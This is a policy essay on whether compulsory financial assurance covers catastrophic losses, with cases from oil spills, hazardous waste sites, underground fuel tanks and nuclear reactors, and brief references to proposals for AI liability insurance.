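The first major vessel spill after the Act caused harm valued at $90 million, but the vessel was required to carry only $10 million of cover, about 11% of that amount. The vessel was probably the Morris J. Berman, a barge that grounded off Puerto Rico in January 1994. The $10 million matches the minimum limit that the Act then set for tank vessels over 3,000 tons. Boyd cites a Coast Guard official as saying that, by 2000, seven vessel spills had exceeded their required cover.

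In a fuller count in 2007, GAO found that 3,389 vessel spills between 1990 and 2006 had led someone to seek reimbursement from the fund. Only 51 of them, or 1.5%, cost $1 million or more. Ten of those 51, or about 0.3% of all the spills, led to claims on the fund for costs above the shipowner's limit.

The ten claims for costs above the limits totaled about $252 million, roughly a quarter of the $860 million to $1.1 billion that the 51 expensive spills cost. A requirement can therefore be enough for 997 accidents in a thousand and still leave others to pay a large share of the total cost. Ten is a minimum count of the spills that cost more than their limits, because others did so without producing a successful claim, either because the limit did not apply or because the responsible party never filed.

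A few accidents make up much of the total cost. Two of the four expensive spills in 2004 accounted for 98% of that year's cost, or about a third of the cost of all 51 spills over 16 years. One was the Athos I. According to the Supreme Court's 2020 opinion in *CITGO v. Frescati*, the ship's liability limit was $45 million and the cleanup cost $143 million, so the limit covered about 31% of the cost. The fund had reimbursed the shipowner $88 million. The court held the refinery company CITGO responsible because it had promised the ship a safe berth, so in this case the government could recover its money from a solvent third party.

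Tank barges had the clearest mismatch between spill costs and liability limits. The 15 barge spills on GAO's list cost an average of about $23 million, while the average limit for those barges was $10.3 million, even after Congress raised the limits in 2006. Barges can carry a lot of oil for their tonnage and often work close to shore. The Coast Guard's *Liability Limits Report 2006* reached a similar conclusion about barges and about cargo ships that carry a lot of fuel. It also noted that payments above the limits generally drained the fund less than its other expenses did, including the annual budgets of the agencies it supports.

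Inflation caused part of the gap. The Act required the executive branch to adjust the limits at least every three years for significant inflation, but it made no adjustments for 16 years. GAO estimated that regular adjustments would have cut the claims above the limits by 16%, or $39 million. The other 84% arose because the original limits were too low, at least for the ships that had the worst spills. More than a year after Congress raised the limits, the Coast Guard had still not issued the rules that would make shipowners prove they could pay the higher sums. It has since adjusted the limits regularly for inflation.

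The fund was weaker than it should have been because its tax of five cents a barrel expired at the end of 1994 and did not resume until April 2006. The balance fell from $1.2 billion in 2000 to $604 million in 2006, below the $1 billion that the fund could legally spend on a single spill. It still met every claim, but only because no catastrophic spill happened in those years.

Shipowners also leave some costs below the limit unpaid. A newspaper analysis in 2000 found that the fund had recovered 19% of the $262 million it had spent on spills since 1990. The Coast Guard said the recovery rate was 60% for cases it had closed. Among the 51 expensive spills, excluding those with claims above the limit, responsible parties had paid 65% of the costs by 2007, leaving $53.9 million unpaid. Some of that went unpaid because nobody could identify the ship, in which case a certificate doesn't help, and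 some because the owner had gone bankrupt or dissolved before the government could collect.

Reported spills have fallen almost every year since 1990, although oil traffic has grown. The certificates are only one possible cause, because the same Act also phased out single-hulled tankers and exposed careless owners to unlimited liability. No rule required certificates for some ships and not others in a way that would separate these effects, as the staggered renewals did for oil wells in Texas.

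### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers, and the well flowed for 87 days. A federal court found that about 3.2 million barrels of oil had reached the sea. The financial assurance rules for offshore facilities, in force since 1998, required far too little coverage for an accident of this size.

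Those rules required cover of $10 million to $150 million, depending on location and the volume of a worst-case spill. The regulator's rule of thumb put the worst case at four times the first day's spill, or four days of flow at that rate. The actual well flowed for almost 22 times as long. The highest band started at 105,000 barrels, so an operator that might spill 3.2 million barrels needed no more cover than one that might spill 105,000.

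By early 2018 BP had put its total cost from the Deepwater Horizon disaster at about $65 billion before tax. Roughly $10 billion of this was fines and penalties, which assurance is not expected to cover. Even the maximum assurance of $150 million would cover less than 0.3% of the remaining $55 billion.

The price of cover before the accident contained almost no information about the risk of a very large loss, because insurers were promising to pay only the first few tens of millions of dollars. The government estimated in 1998 that offshore companies would pay about $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover, and the whole industry $6.3 million a year. Boyd treated low prices like these as a sign that assurance was affordable and cost society little.

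The legal limit for an offshore facility was also low. Its operator had to pay all oil removal costs, but owed at most $75 million in damages unless its conduct voided that limit. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Liability Limits Report 2013* (2013), Deepwater Horizon was the only spill from a facility, as opposed to a vessel, known to have exceeded the limit. In its first year and a half, the claims office that BP financed paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses, over 80 times the $75 million limit.

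The victims got their money mainly because BP chose to pay and was able to. Under heavy political pressure, BP waived the liability limit within months and promised $20 billion for claims and other costs. It probably would have lost the limit's protection anyway, since a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. BP had made about $17 billion in profit in 2009 and had more than $230 billion in assets. Even so, it had to suspend its dividend and sell tens of billions of dollars in assets, and its share price fell by about half.

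In *OPA '90 and Deepwater Horizon*, Lewis (2026), a maritime lawyer, calls the Act one of the best-designed environmental laws of its era and writes in the subtitle that it worked better than anyone could have imagined. The Act's liability rules support this view. They made BP clearly responsible, let people claim for lost income even if no oil had touched their property, and removed the limit on liability for a grossly negligent company. The Act's requirement that companies prove they could pay made almost no difference, because BP would have been just as able to pay without it.

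### A smaller operator at the same well

If the company drilling the well had been worth $1 billion and had held the maximum $150 million of insurance, the two together would have covered about 2% of the $55 billion, even if the company's assets had kept their full value in bankruptcy. The fund could spend at most $1 billion on the accident. BP spent about $14 billion on the response alone, so the cleanup would have used up that $1 billion and left nothing for fishermen and hotels unless Congress voted more.

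The same company would also have been judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages), with less than 2% of the loss at stake. But BP had far more to lose and was still grossly negligent, so having enough assets at stake does not guarantee that a company will be careful.

A small operator might have had richer partners. BP owned 65% of the well, and its two partners together paid BP about $5 billion to settle its claims against them. The Act can also hold co-owners liable, so victims may have someone else to pursue. But this depends on who owns the other shares, and no rule required a financially weak operator to find a richer partner.

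Taylor Energy is the nearest real example. Hurricane Ivan toppled one of its platforms in the Gulf in 2004, and oil leaked from the site for years. The company sold its other oil and gas business in 2008, which left it with little besides the damaged site. In a 2021 settlement it handed over the $432 million remaining in a trust for plugging the wells and paid another $43 million, which the Justice Department described as all its remaining assets. The trust held money because the government had separately required security for decommissioning, and without that requirement only the $43 million would have been available.

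### Changes after 2010

The House of Representatives voted in July 2010 to abolish the limit on damages from offshore facilities, but the Senate never passed the bill. Smaller companies had argued that unlimited liability, or a much larger insurance requirement, would leave the Gulf to the few oil majors that could insure themselves. The objection is serious because almost no private insurance is available for a $55 billion loss. That shortage is just as much a reason to doubt that a company with $1 billion should drill a well that could cause such a loss.

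The Interior Department split up the agency that had regulated offshore drilling and tightened the safety rules, but it could do little about the damages limit beyond adjusting it for inflation. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management made two such adjustments, raising the original 1990 limit of $75 million to $133.65 million in 2014 and to $167.8 million in 2023.

In 2010, Congress also extended the certificate programme for ships to smaller tank vessels. Eleven years later, the U.S. Coast Guard's final rule, *Financial Responsibility* (2021), applied the requirement to all tank vessels over 100 gross tons. For offshore facilities, the Act limits the assurance a regulator may demand to $150 million, and this limit is not adjusted for inflation. An operator's assurance can therefore now be smaller than its capped liability for damages, even without counting the cost of removing the oil.

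## Hazardous waste sites and the Superfund assurance rule that was never issued

Two American laws deal with hazardous waste on land. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) governs sites that treat, store or dispose of waste today. Their owners must show in advance that they can pay to close the site and to compensate neighbours after an accident. The Superfund law of 1980, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), governs the cleanup of contaminated sites. It lets EPA make present owners, past owners and the companies that produced the waste pay for the cleanup, usually without proving fault. A federal fund can pay when none of them can.

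In section 108(b) of the Superfund law, Congress also told the government to require assurance from industries that might create new contaminated sites. By the end of 2020 EPA had considered four industries and declined to issue a rule for any of them.

### What a working waste site must assure

Closing a waste site is an end-of-life obligation. Like mine operators, owners estimate the cost as if they were hiring an outside contractor to do the work. The owner of a hazardous waste landfill must also provide for 30 years of maintenance and groundwater monitoring. States run most of the programme. Owners can use the instruments described earlier, from trust funds to corporate guarantees.

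eCFR's *Liability requirements*, the federal rules as they stood in July 2026, requires owners to carry liability cover of $1 million per accident and $2 million a year for sudden events such as explosions. Owners of landfills, waste ponds and similar sites also need $3 million per accident and $6 million a year for gradual harm, such as a slow leak into groundwater. These are the same sums EPA chose in January 1981, although consumer prices have more than tripled since. They apply per owner, so a company with 20 landfills needs no more cover than a company with one. EPA's regional officials can demand more where they think the risk justifies it.

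EPA nearly dropped the accident requirement before it took effect. In October 1981 it announced that it would propose doing so, but almost none of the waste companies, insurers, members of Congress and state agencies that responded wanted the requirement removed. Some feared that people would fight new waste sites harder if nobody had to insure them. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste* (1982) concluded that the requirement was desirable, though not "necessary", and kept it.

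Insurance was hard to find at first. Boyd cites a GAO survey in which 44% of waste companies that had sought pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991 had been refused at least once. He blames much of the shortage on Superfund. The law had made companies liable for contamination that predated it, so an insurer that meant to cover only future leaks could end up paying for an old one.

### Estimates that were too low

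In the best-known review of closure cost estimates, EPA's office for the south-eastern states checked 100 facilities and found that 89 had estimated too little, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001). The shortfall was about $450 million in total, or about $5 million for each of the 89. A second study covered 35 facilities in one state and found that most of their estimates were also too low, by a combined $91 million for closure and $1.7 million for care after closure.

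The two studies seem to have compared the owners' estimates with EPA's own cost estimates, not with final bills. The regional office separately found facilities whose actual costs were well above their estimates. The inspector general did not report the total of the 100 facilities' estimates, so we can't calculate a coverage ratio from the $450 million. Some owners estimated too much, but it is hard to explain by chance why 89 out of 100 estimated too little.

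A low estimate makes a bond or policy cheaper and the financial test for a corporate guarantee easier to pass. State staff often had little to check the figures against. One official recalled that, before the state had software for the job, estimates for very similar fuel-blending plants ranged from $100,000 to $5 million.

The inspector general also sampled closed hazardous waste sites in nine states and found that 19% of the sampled sites had no financial assurance. In most of those cases the owner had not complied, often because of financial trouble.

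Others relied on captive insurers, which belong to the company they insure. Suppose a site owner has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and its insurer has a 1% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02%. If the insurer is a captive that fails whenever its parent does, the chance is 2%. EPA had assumed that these failures were independent when it judged how safe each instrument was.

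The 30-year period for monitoring closed landfills was a compromise that was not based on research. State officials thought that a fifth of the sampled sites would need care for longer, and they had not assessed nearly three-quarters of them. Care in the 30th year would cost an average of about $96,000 a site, and at most sites the assurance would then end. The inspector general projected that the nine states could be paying almost $19 million a year for these sites by 2030. That figure is probably too high for routine care, because it assumes that every unassessed site will keep needing the same amount. However, it excludes the cost of any unexpected cleanup.

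EPA was slow to find out how common these problems were. Its inspector general reported in *Continued EPA Leadership Will Support State Needs for Information and Guidance* (2005) that the agency lacked adequate data on financial assurance at waste sites. Eleven years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2016) warned of "significant data gaps" and invalid instruments, this time at Superfund sites as well.

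### The Exide smelter in Vernon

For about 90 years, Exide and earlier owners recycled lead batteries at a smelter in Vernon, an industrial city just outside Los Angeles. Lead from the plant settled on nearby homes. California let the plant run for more than three decades without a full permit and never made the company set aside enough money for the cleanup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues to recover costs for Exide lead cleanup* (2020).

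Exide's original bond for the Vernon plant was $11.16 million, according to ABC7's *Exide allowed to abandon Vernon battery recycling plant*. Before the plant closed, California's Department of Toxic Substances Control ordered Exide to raise its closure assurance to $38.6 million and put $9 million into a trust for cleaning nearby homes, according to Recycling Today. The department refused the plant a permit in 2015, and the plant closed. Exide filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

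By October 2024 the cleanup had cost more than $750 million, and the state had collected $29 million from the company, according to Public Health Watch (2024). The bankruptcy settlement published by the Department of Justice provided about $2.6 million in cash and potentially $26.5 million from financial assurance, which is consistent with the $29 million figure.

| Sum | Amount | Share of $750 million |
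|---|---|---|
| Original bond | $11.16 million | 0.015 |
| Closure assurance the state ordered | $38.6 million | 0.05 |
| Assurance available in bankruptcy | about $26.5 million | 0.035 |
| Everything collected from Exide | $29 million | 0.04 |

Exide's financial assurance in bankruptcy was about $12 million less than the state had ordered. The company had already taken down one of the plant's buildings by then, which may explain some of the difference.

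These ratios are even lower than those for most of the failed mines, but the assurance and the cost were partly for different things. The closure assurance was meant for dismantling the plant, whereas most of the money was spent on the neighbourhood. Only the $9 million trust was for homes. The accident rules would not have helped much either, since even the $3 million required for gradual harm at landfills is 0.4% of the cost.

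The state started cleaning homes before it had the money from Exide, because the danger was urgent and the company disputed how much of the lead it was responsible for. By June 2020 the legislature had provided nearly $260 million, mostly as loans that it expected the department to repay with money from Exide. That October the California State Auditor (2020) estimated that the project would cost nearly $650 million, an estimate that has already proved too low.

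When Exide failed, it sold its American transport, recycling and industrial power operations for $178.6 million, but the money went to secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. California has since sued earlier operators of the plant.

A bond for the full cost was probably never available. A surety would have had to guarantee $750 million for a company whose main American businesses later sold for less than a quarter of that. If the state had insisted on one, the plant would almost certainly have closed earlier. That may well have been the right result, as with Shavell's plant that nobody should run, but officials would have needed to know the cost while the plant was still operating.

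When pollution has already escaped, California doesn't require financial assurance for the cleanup until the state has approved a plan for the work, which can take years. Capital & Main's *Who Pays When Polluting Companies Shut Down?* found the same delay at Rho-Chem, a solvent recycler that had not yet had to provide assurance for most of its cleanup, though its site had been polluting soil and groundwater for decades. Sean Hecht, who used to litigate such cases for the state, said that companies can also threaten bankruptcy or job losses to keep the required amount down.

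### Thirty-seven years to a decision under Superfund

Section 108(b) could have covered a case like Exide, because Superfund assurance would pay for releases of hazardous substances and not just for orderly closure. The Superfund law already requires assurance from ships, and the $300 a ton in the tanker calculation came from that requirement. For facilities on land, Congress left the government to choose the industries and the amounts, and gave it until December 1983 to say which industries it would start with.

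EPA named no industries until environmental groups sued. In February 2009 a federal court in California ordered the agency to publish its list, and in July it put hardrock mining first. In January 2010 it added three industries for study: chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power. When no rule followed, the groups went to court again, and in 2016 EPA agreed to a timetable in a consent order.

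EPA published its proposed rule for hardrock mines on 11 January 2017. It estimated that 221 mines would need to assure about $7.1 billion, an average of $32 million each. The rule would have cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That is 1.6% to 2.4% of the assured sum, within the usual range for environmental bonds.

On 1 December 2017, under a new administration, EPA decided to issue no rule.

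### Whether modern mines still needed it

EPA argued mainly that the problem was in the past. Many of the worst sites came from practices that would now be illegal, so the agency excluded historic mines from its risk assessment. Modern mines had to follow federal and state environmental rules and post reclamation bonds, and private companies were paying for the cleanup at the sites described in the proposal. EPA accepted that some risk remained but thought it too small to justify requiring more financial assurance.

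EPA also estimated that the proposed rule would save the government only about $15 million a year and cost the industry $7 to $11 for every dollar the government saved. It worried that a federal rule might override state bonding requirements, and that guarantors would refuse to take part because claimants could sue them directly.

The cost comparison is the strongest of these points, but it depends on the $15 million figure, which covers only public spending and so leaves out any harm the rule might have prevented by making mine operators more careful. The figure also seems low beside GAO's finding that federal agencies spent an average of $290 million a year on abandoned hardrock mines over a decade, about a third of which was reimbursed. EPA would reply that most of that money went to old mines, but nobody knows how many of today's mines will end up the same way.

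The argument from existing bonds is weaker. BLM's bonds had improved a great deal by 2017, but they cover planned reclamation, and the collapse at the Eagle mine in Yukon showed how an accident can use up money meant for closure. Summitville was also a modern mine that regulators were monitoring. Private companies are paying at some sites, but this is reassuring only while they stay solvent.

EPA's doubts about the supply of financial assurance are more reasonable. When insurers raised the same objection over ships, new guarantors stepped in, but the shipowners' clubs backed them. Mines had no such backing, and sureties had already withdrawn from that market once, in 2002.

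The environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that when Congress told EPA to match assurance to the "degree and duration of risk", it meant risk to health and the environment as well as to public money. In July 2019 the court ruled for EPA, holding that the agency could reasonably read the phrase to mean financial risk. The court was deciding whether the law permitted EPA's reading, so the ruling is only weak evidence about how safe modern mines are.

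In December 2020 EPA also decided against rules for chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power, largely for the same reasons. It could reconsider, because section 108(b) is still law, but each of those industries could cite the 2017 decision against a new rule.

The public meanwhile continues to pay for polluters who have disappeared. An EPA study that Boyd cites estimated these polluters' shares of cleanup costs, known as "orphan shares", at $150 million to $420 million a year for the sites on Superfund's priority list. Other companies connected to a site often have to cover much of this, because the law can hold any one of them liable for the whole cleanup.

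### Fuel tanks: does the price of insurance change behaviour?

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and leak into groundwater. Under a 1984 amendment to RCRA, station owners must be able to pay $1 million per leak, and most other tank owners $500,000, according to eCFR's *Amount and scope of required financial responsibility*. A typical leak costs about $125,000 to clean up, so the required sum is usually more than enough.

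Small owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, and many states responded by setting up funds to pay for leaks. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax covered the rest.

Michigan created a natural test of Boyd's complaint about such flat charges when it closed its fund. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, using state records on about 236,000 tanks. All three states had set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money, while Indiana's had never had financial trouble. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

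Unlike the state funds, private insurers charged according to risk. At one large insurer, the basic premium in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a set of unprotected steel tanks from 1975.

These differences were large enough to influence when owners replaced their tanks. For a station with three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old, replacement would cut the premium by up to $1,096 a tank, or about $3,300 a year. Replacing them a year sooner costs the owner roughly $2,700, mostly in interest, so it makes financial sense to go ahead. In a state with a flat fee, the owner saves nothing on the premium and does better to wait.

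The table shows the average number of leaks reported each year for every 100 facilities, including those that had closed.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall in leaks per 100 | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49.0% |

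Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by 1998. But the rate fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. At those stations, the average number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The rest came from stations that closed. The ones Michigan lost had leaked more often, though it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did. Boomhower's study of Texas oil wells likewise found that part of the improvement came from the worst operators leaving.

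The size of the effect depends on how one projects the other states' experience onto Michigan, which started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If Michigan's leak rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.50, and only the further drop to 2.56 could be attributed to private insurance. Insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200, which is still a substantial benefit.

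Reported leaks might also have fallen because owners began to hide them, since a claim now raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because failing to report a leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before buying it. Some Michigan owners may also have rushed to report old leaks while the state would still pay, which would exaggerate the later fall. This could hardly account for the whole fall, because Michigan's rate was above Illinois's every year up to 1995 and below it in most years afterwards.

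The more basic limit is that only one state, Michigan, changed its system. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for other events in Michigan at about the same time that might have affected the results. The study recommends repeating the work in the nine states that had since closed their own funds to new claims.

Tank owners in all three states had to be insured, so the study is about how insurance is priced, not whether the law should require it. It is good evidence for Shavell's theory that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe the risk. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, a companion paper by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), adds that fines have little effect on small tank owners who can escape them through bankruptcy.

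However, fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure well. An insurer can learn most of what it needs from a tank's age and construction. Insurers also had plenty of claims to use in setting prices, because the country still had about 6,300 new leaks a year when the study appeared.

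## Nuclear reactors and oil trains: compulsory insurance against rare disasters

Unlike insurers of fuel tanks, insurers of American nuclear reactors have only one serious accident to learn from, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Congress made reactor owners carry insurance in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when the industry had almost no record.

The Act also capped what the industry would have to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the general view at the time was that utilities and reactor suppliers would not go ahead without a cap. Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently in 2024, and it can now cover new reactors licensed by the end of 2065.

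In return for the cap, a reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, including any that would otherwise fall on its suppliers. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the reactor owner's insurance is the only insurance covering most victims.

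### The two layers

The owner of a large reactor must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies, which describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit, so claims from one accident reduce what is left for the next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5 million in 2025, which is 0.3% of the limit.

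If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally. They do this through retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident and are capped at $158.026 million per reactor. If the premiums don't cover the cost, the Commission can add a 5% surcharge. Some writers on AI want developers to share liability in a similar way.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
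|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15,012 million |
| Total before surcharge | | $15,512 million |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901 million | $751 million |
| Total available | | $16,263 million |

The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and one closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) counts only the 94 and gives a total of $15.35 billion before the surcharge. Congress decides whether to provide more money above the limit. The Act sets out a procedure for this but does not specify where the money would come from.

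The total cover depends on how many reactors are in the scheme. Thirteen American reactors closed permanently between 2013 and April 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). If all of them left the scheme, cover fell by about $2.1 billion at today's rate. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, which would restore $474 million.

Victims might also have to wait for full payment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits the retrospective premium to $24.714 million per reactor in any year for one accident. All 95 reactors together would therefore pay at most $2.35 billion a year, so the full $15 billion would take more than six years to arrive. After Deepwater Horizon, BP's claims office paid victims at nearly twice that yearly rate.

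### Whether the other owners would pay

Nobody holds the $15 billion in advance. Each owner must show every year that it could pay its share, using a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or a certified financial statement showing enough cash or cash flow. The financial statement is similar to the self-bonds that failed in the coal industry.

But the nuclear rules have a backstop that coal regulators lacked. If a reactor's owner doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on the owner's behalf and then has a claim on all the owner's assets. An owner that can repay the Commission but refuses risks losing its licence.

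Retrospective premiums avoid one weakness of the coal bond pools, which had to raise their money in advance from a shrinking tax base. But as with the pools, a single event can hurt every member. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and few restarted for years. If something similar happened in the United States, owners would owe premiums on reactors that were earning nothing. The annual instalment is small compared with a working reactor's revenue, which can be several hundred million dollars, but owners of an idle reactor would still have to pay for its staff and safety systems.

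### Small reactors

Reactors that can generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity are not part of the second layer. Their owners need between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, depending on the reactor's size and the local population. The formula starts at $185 for each kilowatt of heat, so a reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat in a thinly populated area needs $37 million. The federal government would then pay up to $500 million more, and liability is capped at the combined total.

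One policy covers every reactor at a site. NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, 462 megawatts in all, so a single policy of at most $74 million would cover it. Six slightly larger reactors of 120 megawatts each at one site would count as a single reactor, and their operator would owe at most $165.9 million in retrospective premiums, compared with $995.6 million for six full-sized reactors.

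These rules made little difference when every commercial reactor was large. Developers are now seeking approval for new designs, several of them small, including ones of 75 and 80 megawatts. They expect the small reactors to be safer, and a smaller reactor contains less radioactive material. But the public will carry most of the insured risk for these designs, which have the shortest operating record.

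### Three Mile Island

When the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters were ready to hand out money for living expenses. They asked people to return any unspent money and got back several thousand dollars. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action for economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

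The insurers paid about $71 million, including litigation costs. The first layer had $140 million available, so the coverage ratio was about 2.0. No American accident has cost the public more than the first layer could pay, so nobody has yet had to collect a retrospective premium.

The $71 million excludes damage to the plant. Cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion, far more than the owner's property insurance paid. The Commission responded by requiring each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The Eagle mine in Yukon lacked this kind of cover.

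### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japanese law made the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit but required it to hold only 120 billion yen of security.

TEPCO had paid about 11.74 trillion yen in compensation by 31 July 2026, according to its Fukushima progress report, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). The company expects the total to reach 13.76 trillion yen.

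| Accident | Assured sum | Compensation | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | $140 million | $71 million | 2.0 |
| Fukushima, paid by July 2026 | ¥120 billion | ¥11.74 trillion | 0.010 |
| Fukushima, expected total | ¥120 billion | ¥13.76 trillion | 0.009 |

About 3.77 trillion yen of the compensation agreed so far is for decontaminating land, which some countries would count as a government expense. Excluding it raises the ratio to 0.015. None of these figures includes the cost of dismantling the reactors. One of the largest items, 2.16 trillion yen, went to businesses that could not ship their products or whose customers stopped buying them, compared with 1.34 trillion yen agreed for the mental distress of individuals.

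Nobody could have set the right sum soon after the accident, let alone before it. In October 2011, seven months after the meltdowns, TEPCO estimated the compensation at 1.01 trillion yen. The estimate has since grown more than thirteenfold, and it rose by another 87 billion yen in March 2026.

Unlimited liability was worth only as much as TEPCO could pay, and TEPCO could not cover the damage from the accident on its own. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the company had received 188.9 billion yen under its government indemnity contract, which covered earthquakes because private insurers would not. (The sum exceeds 120 billion yen probably because TEPCO also had a contract for its neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant.) TEPCO had also received 11.55 trillion yen in grants from a state-backed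 corporation that Japan set up after the accident. These grants equalled about 98% of what TEPCO had paid out.

TEPCO and the other Japanese nuclear companies contribute to that corporation every year to repay much of the money. These contributions resemble retrospective premiums, but Japan designed them after the accident and the state had to advance the cash.

The American system would have done better, but it would still have left much of the damage uncovered. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima's damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the liability limit for an accident releasing radiation from three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion, for a coverage ratio of at most 0.53. This assumes each reactor counts as a separate incident, with its own round of retrospective premiums. If the courts treated the whole disaster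 as one incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion and the ratio at most 0.18.

Most countries require much less financial security than the United States. Germany, which like Japan makes operators liable without limit, requires 2.5 billion euros. France requires 700 million euros, and Canada C$1 billion. No single insurer or national pool offers anything close to $16 billion, and the United States reaches that amount only because it can collect from the operators of 94 working reactors.

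### Whether the insurers made reactors safer

Cristian Trout, a researcher who favours a similar scheme for AI, argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that nuclear insurers reduced the risk of accidents as well as paying for them. Trout relies mainly on a doctoral thesis by Gudgel and a book by the political scientist Joseph Rees. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners its reports and recommendations. With so few accidents to learn from, its underwriters also have to model how a reactor might fail.

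The other main insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the utilities that sells the compulsory on-site cover. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and passes on good practice. In one case that Rees describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

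This is better evidence of monitoring than anything in the record of mining bonds. Inspectors who have run reactors can observe much of the training and supervision that Shavell thought insurers would miss. The nuclear insurers also have little competition, so a reactor owner cannot look for a less careful one, as West Virginia's coal companies could.

It's harder to show that any of this prevented accidents. Federal regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, just as the institute began its inspections, and every American plant was subject to both. There were no uninsured reactors to use for comparison, whereas Texas had unbonded oil companies. Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether their rate changed. The industry itself created the institute, so the insurers can claim credit for making membership compulsory but not for everything the inspectors did.

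Any effect the insurers had probably did not come through premiums. A single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for its liability policy. Even a 50% discount for good conduct would save it only $550,000, which is trivial for a plant that earns hundreds of millions. A reactor owner will respond more to an inspector who can threaten its insurance, which it needs to keep its licence.

The retrospective premium gives no discount at all. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm. The site's policy pays the first $500 million and the 95 reactors split the rest, at $100 million each. A company whose only reactor caused the accident pays 1% of the harm, the same as a company whose only reactor has never had a problem. Trout (2024) similarly complains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the fees the government charged for indemnifying reactors depended only on a plant's maximum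 power, so they gave the owner no reason to run it more carefully.

Equal shares do give owners a reason to watch one another, since 99% of the shared cost of an accident would fall on the other 94 reactors. Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other*. I think the title describes the owners' shared exposure to public opinion at least as well as their shared premiums, because an accident at one plant can turn voters and regulators against all of them. Each owner would also lose a reactor worth billions of dollars in a meltdown, so it has a strong reason to prevent one whatever the liability rules.

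*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is more guarded than the earlier papers. It accepts that insurance often makes people less careful, and that insurers competing for business have underpriced risks and failed to monitor their clients. It concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophic accidents and when a specialised monopoly or mutual provides it. Nuclear power meets both conditions, but so few other industries do that the theory is hard to test. Trout now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the paper.

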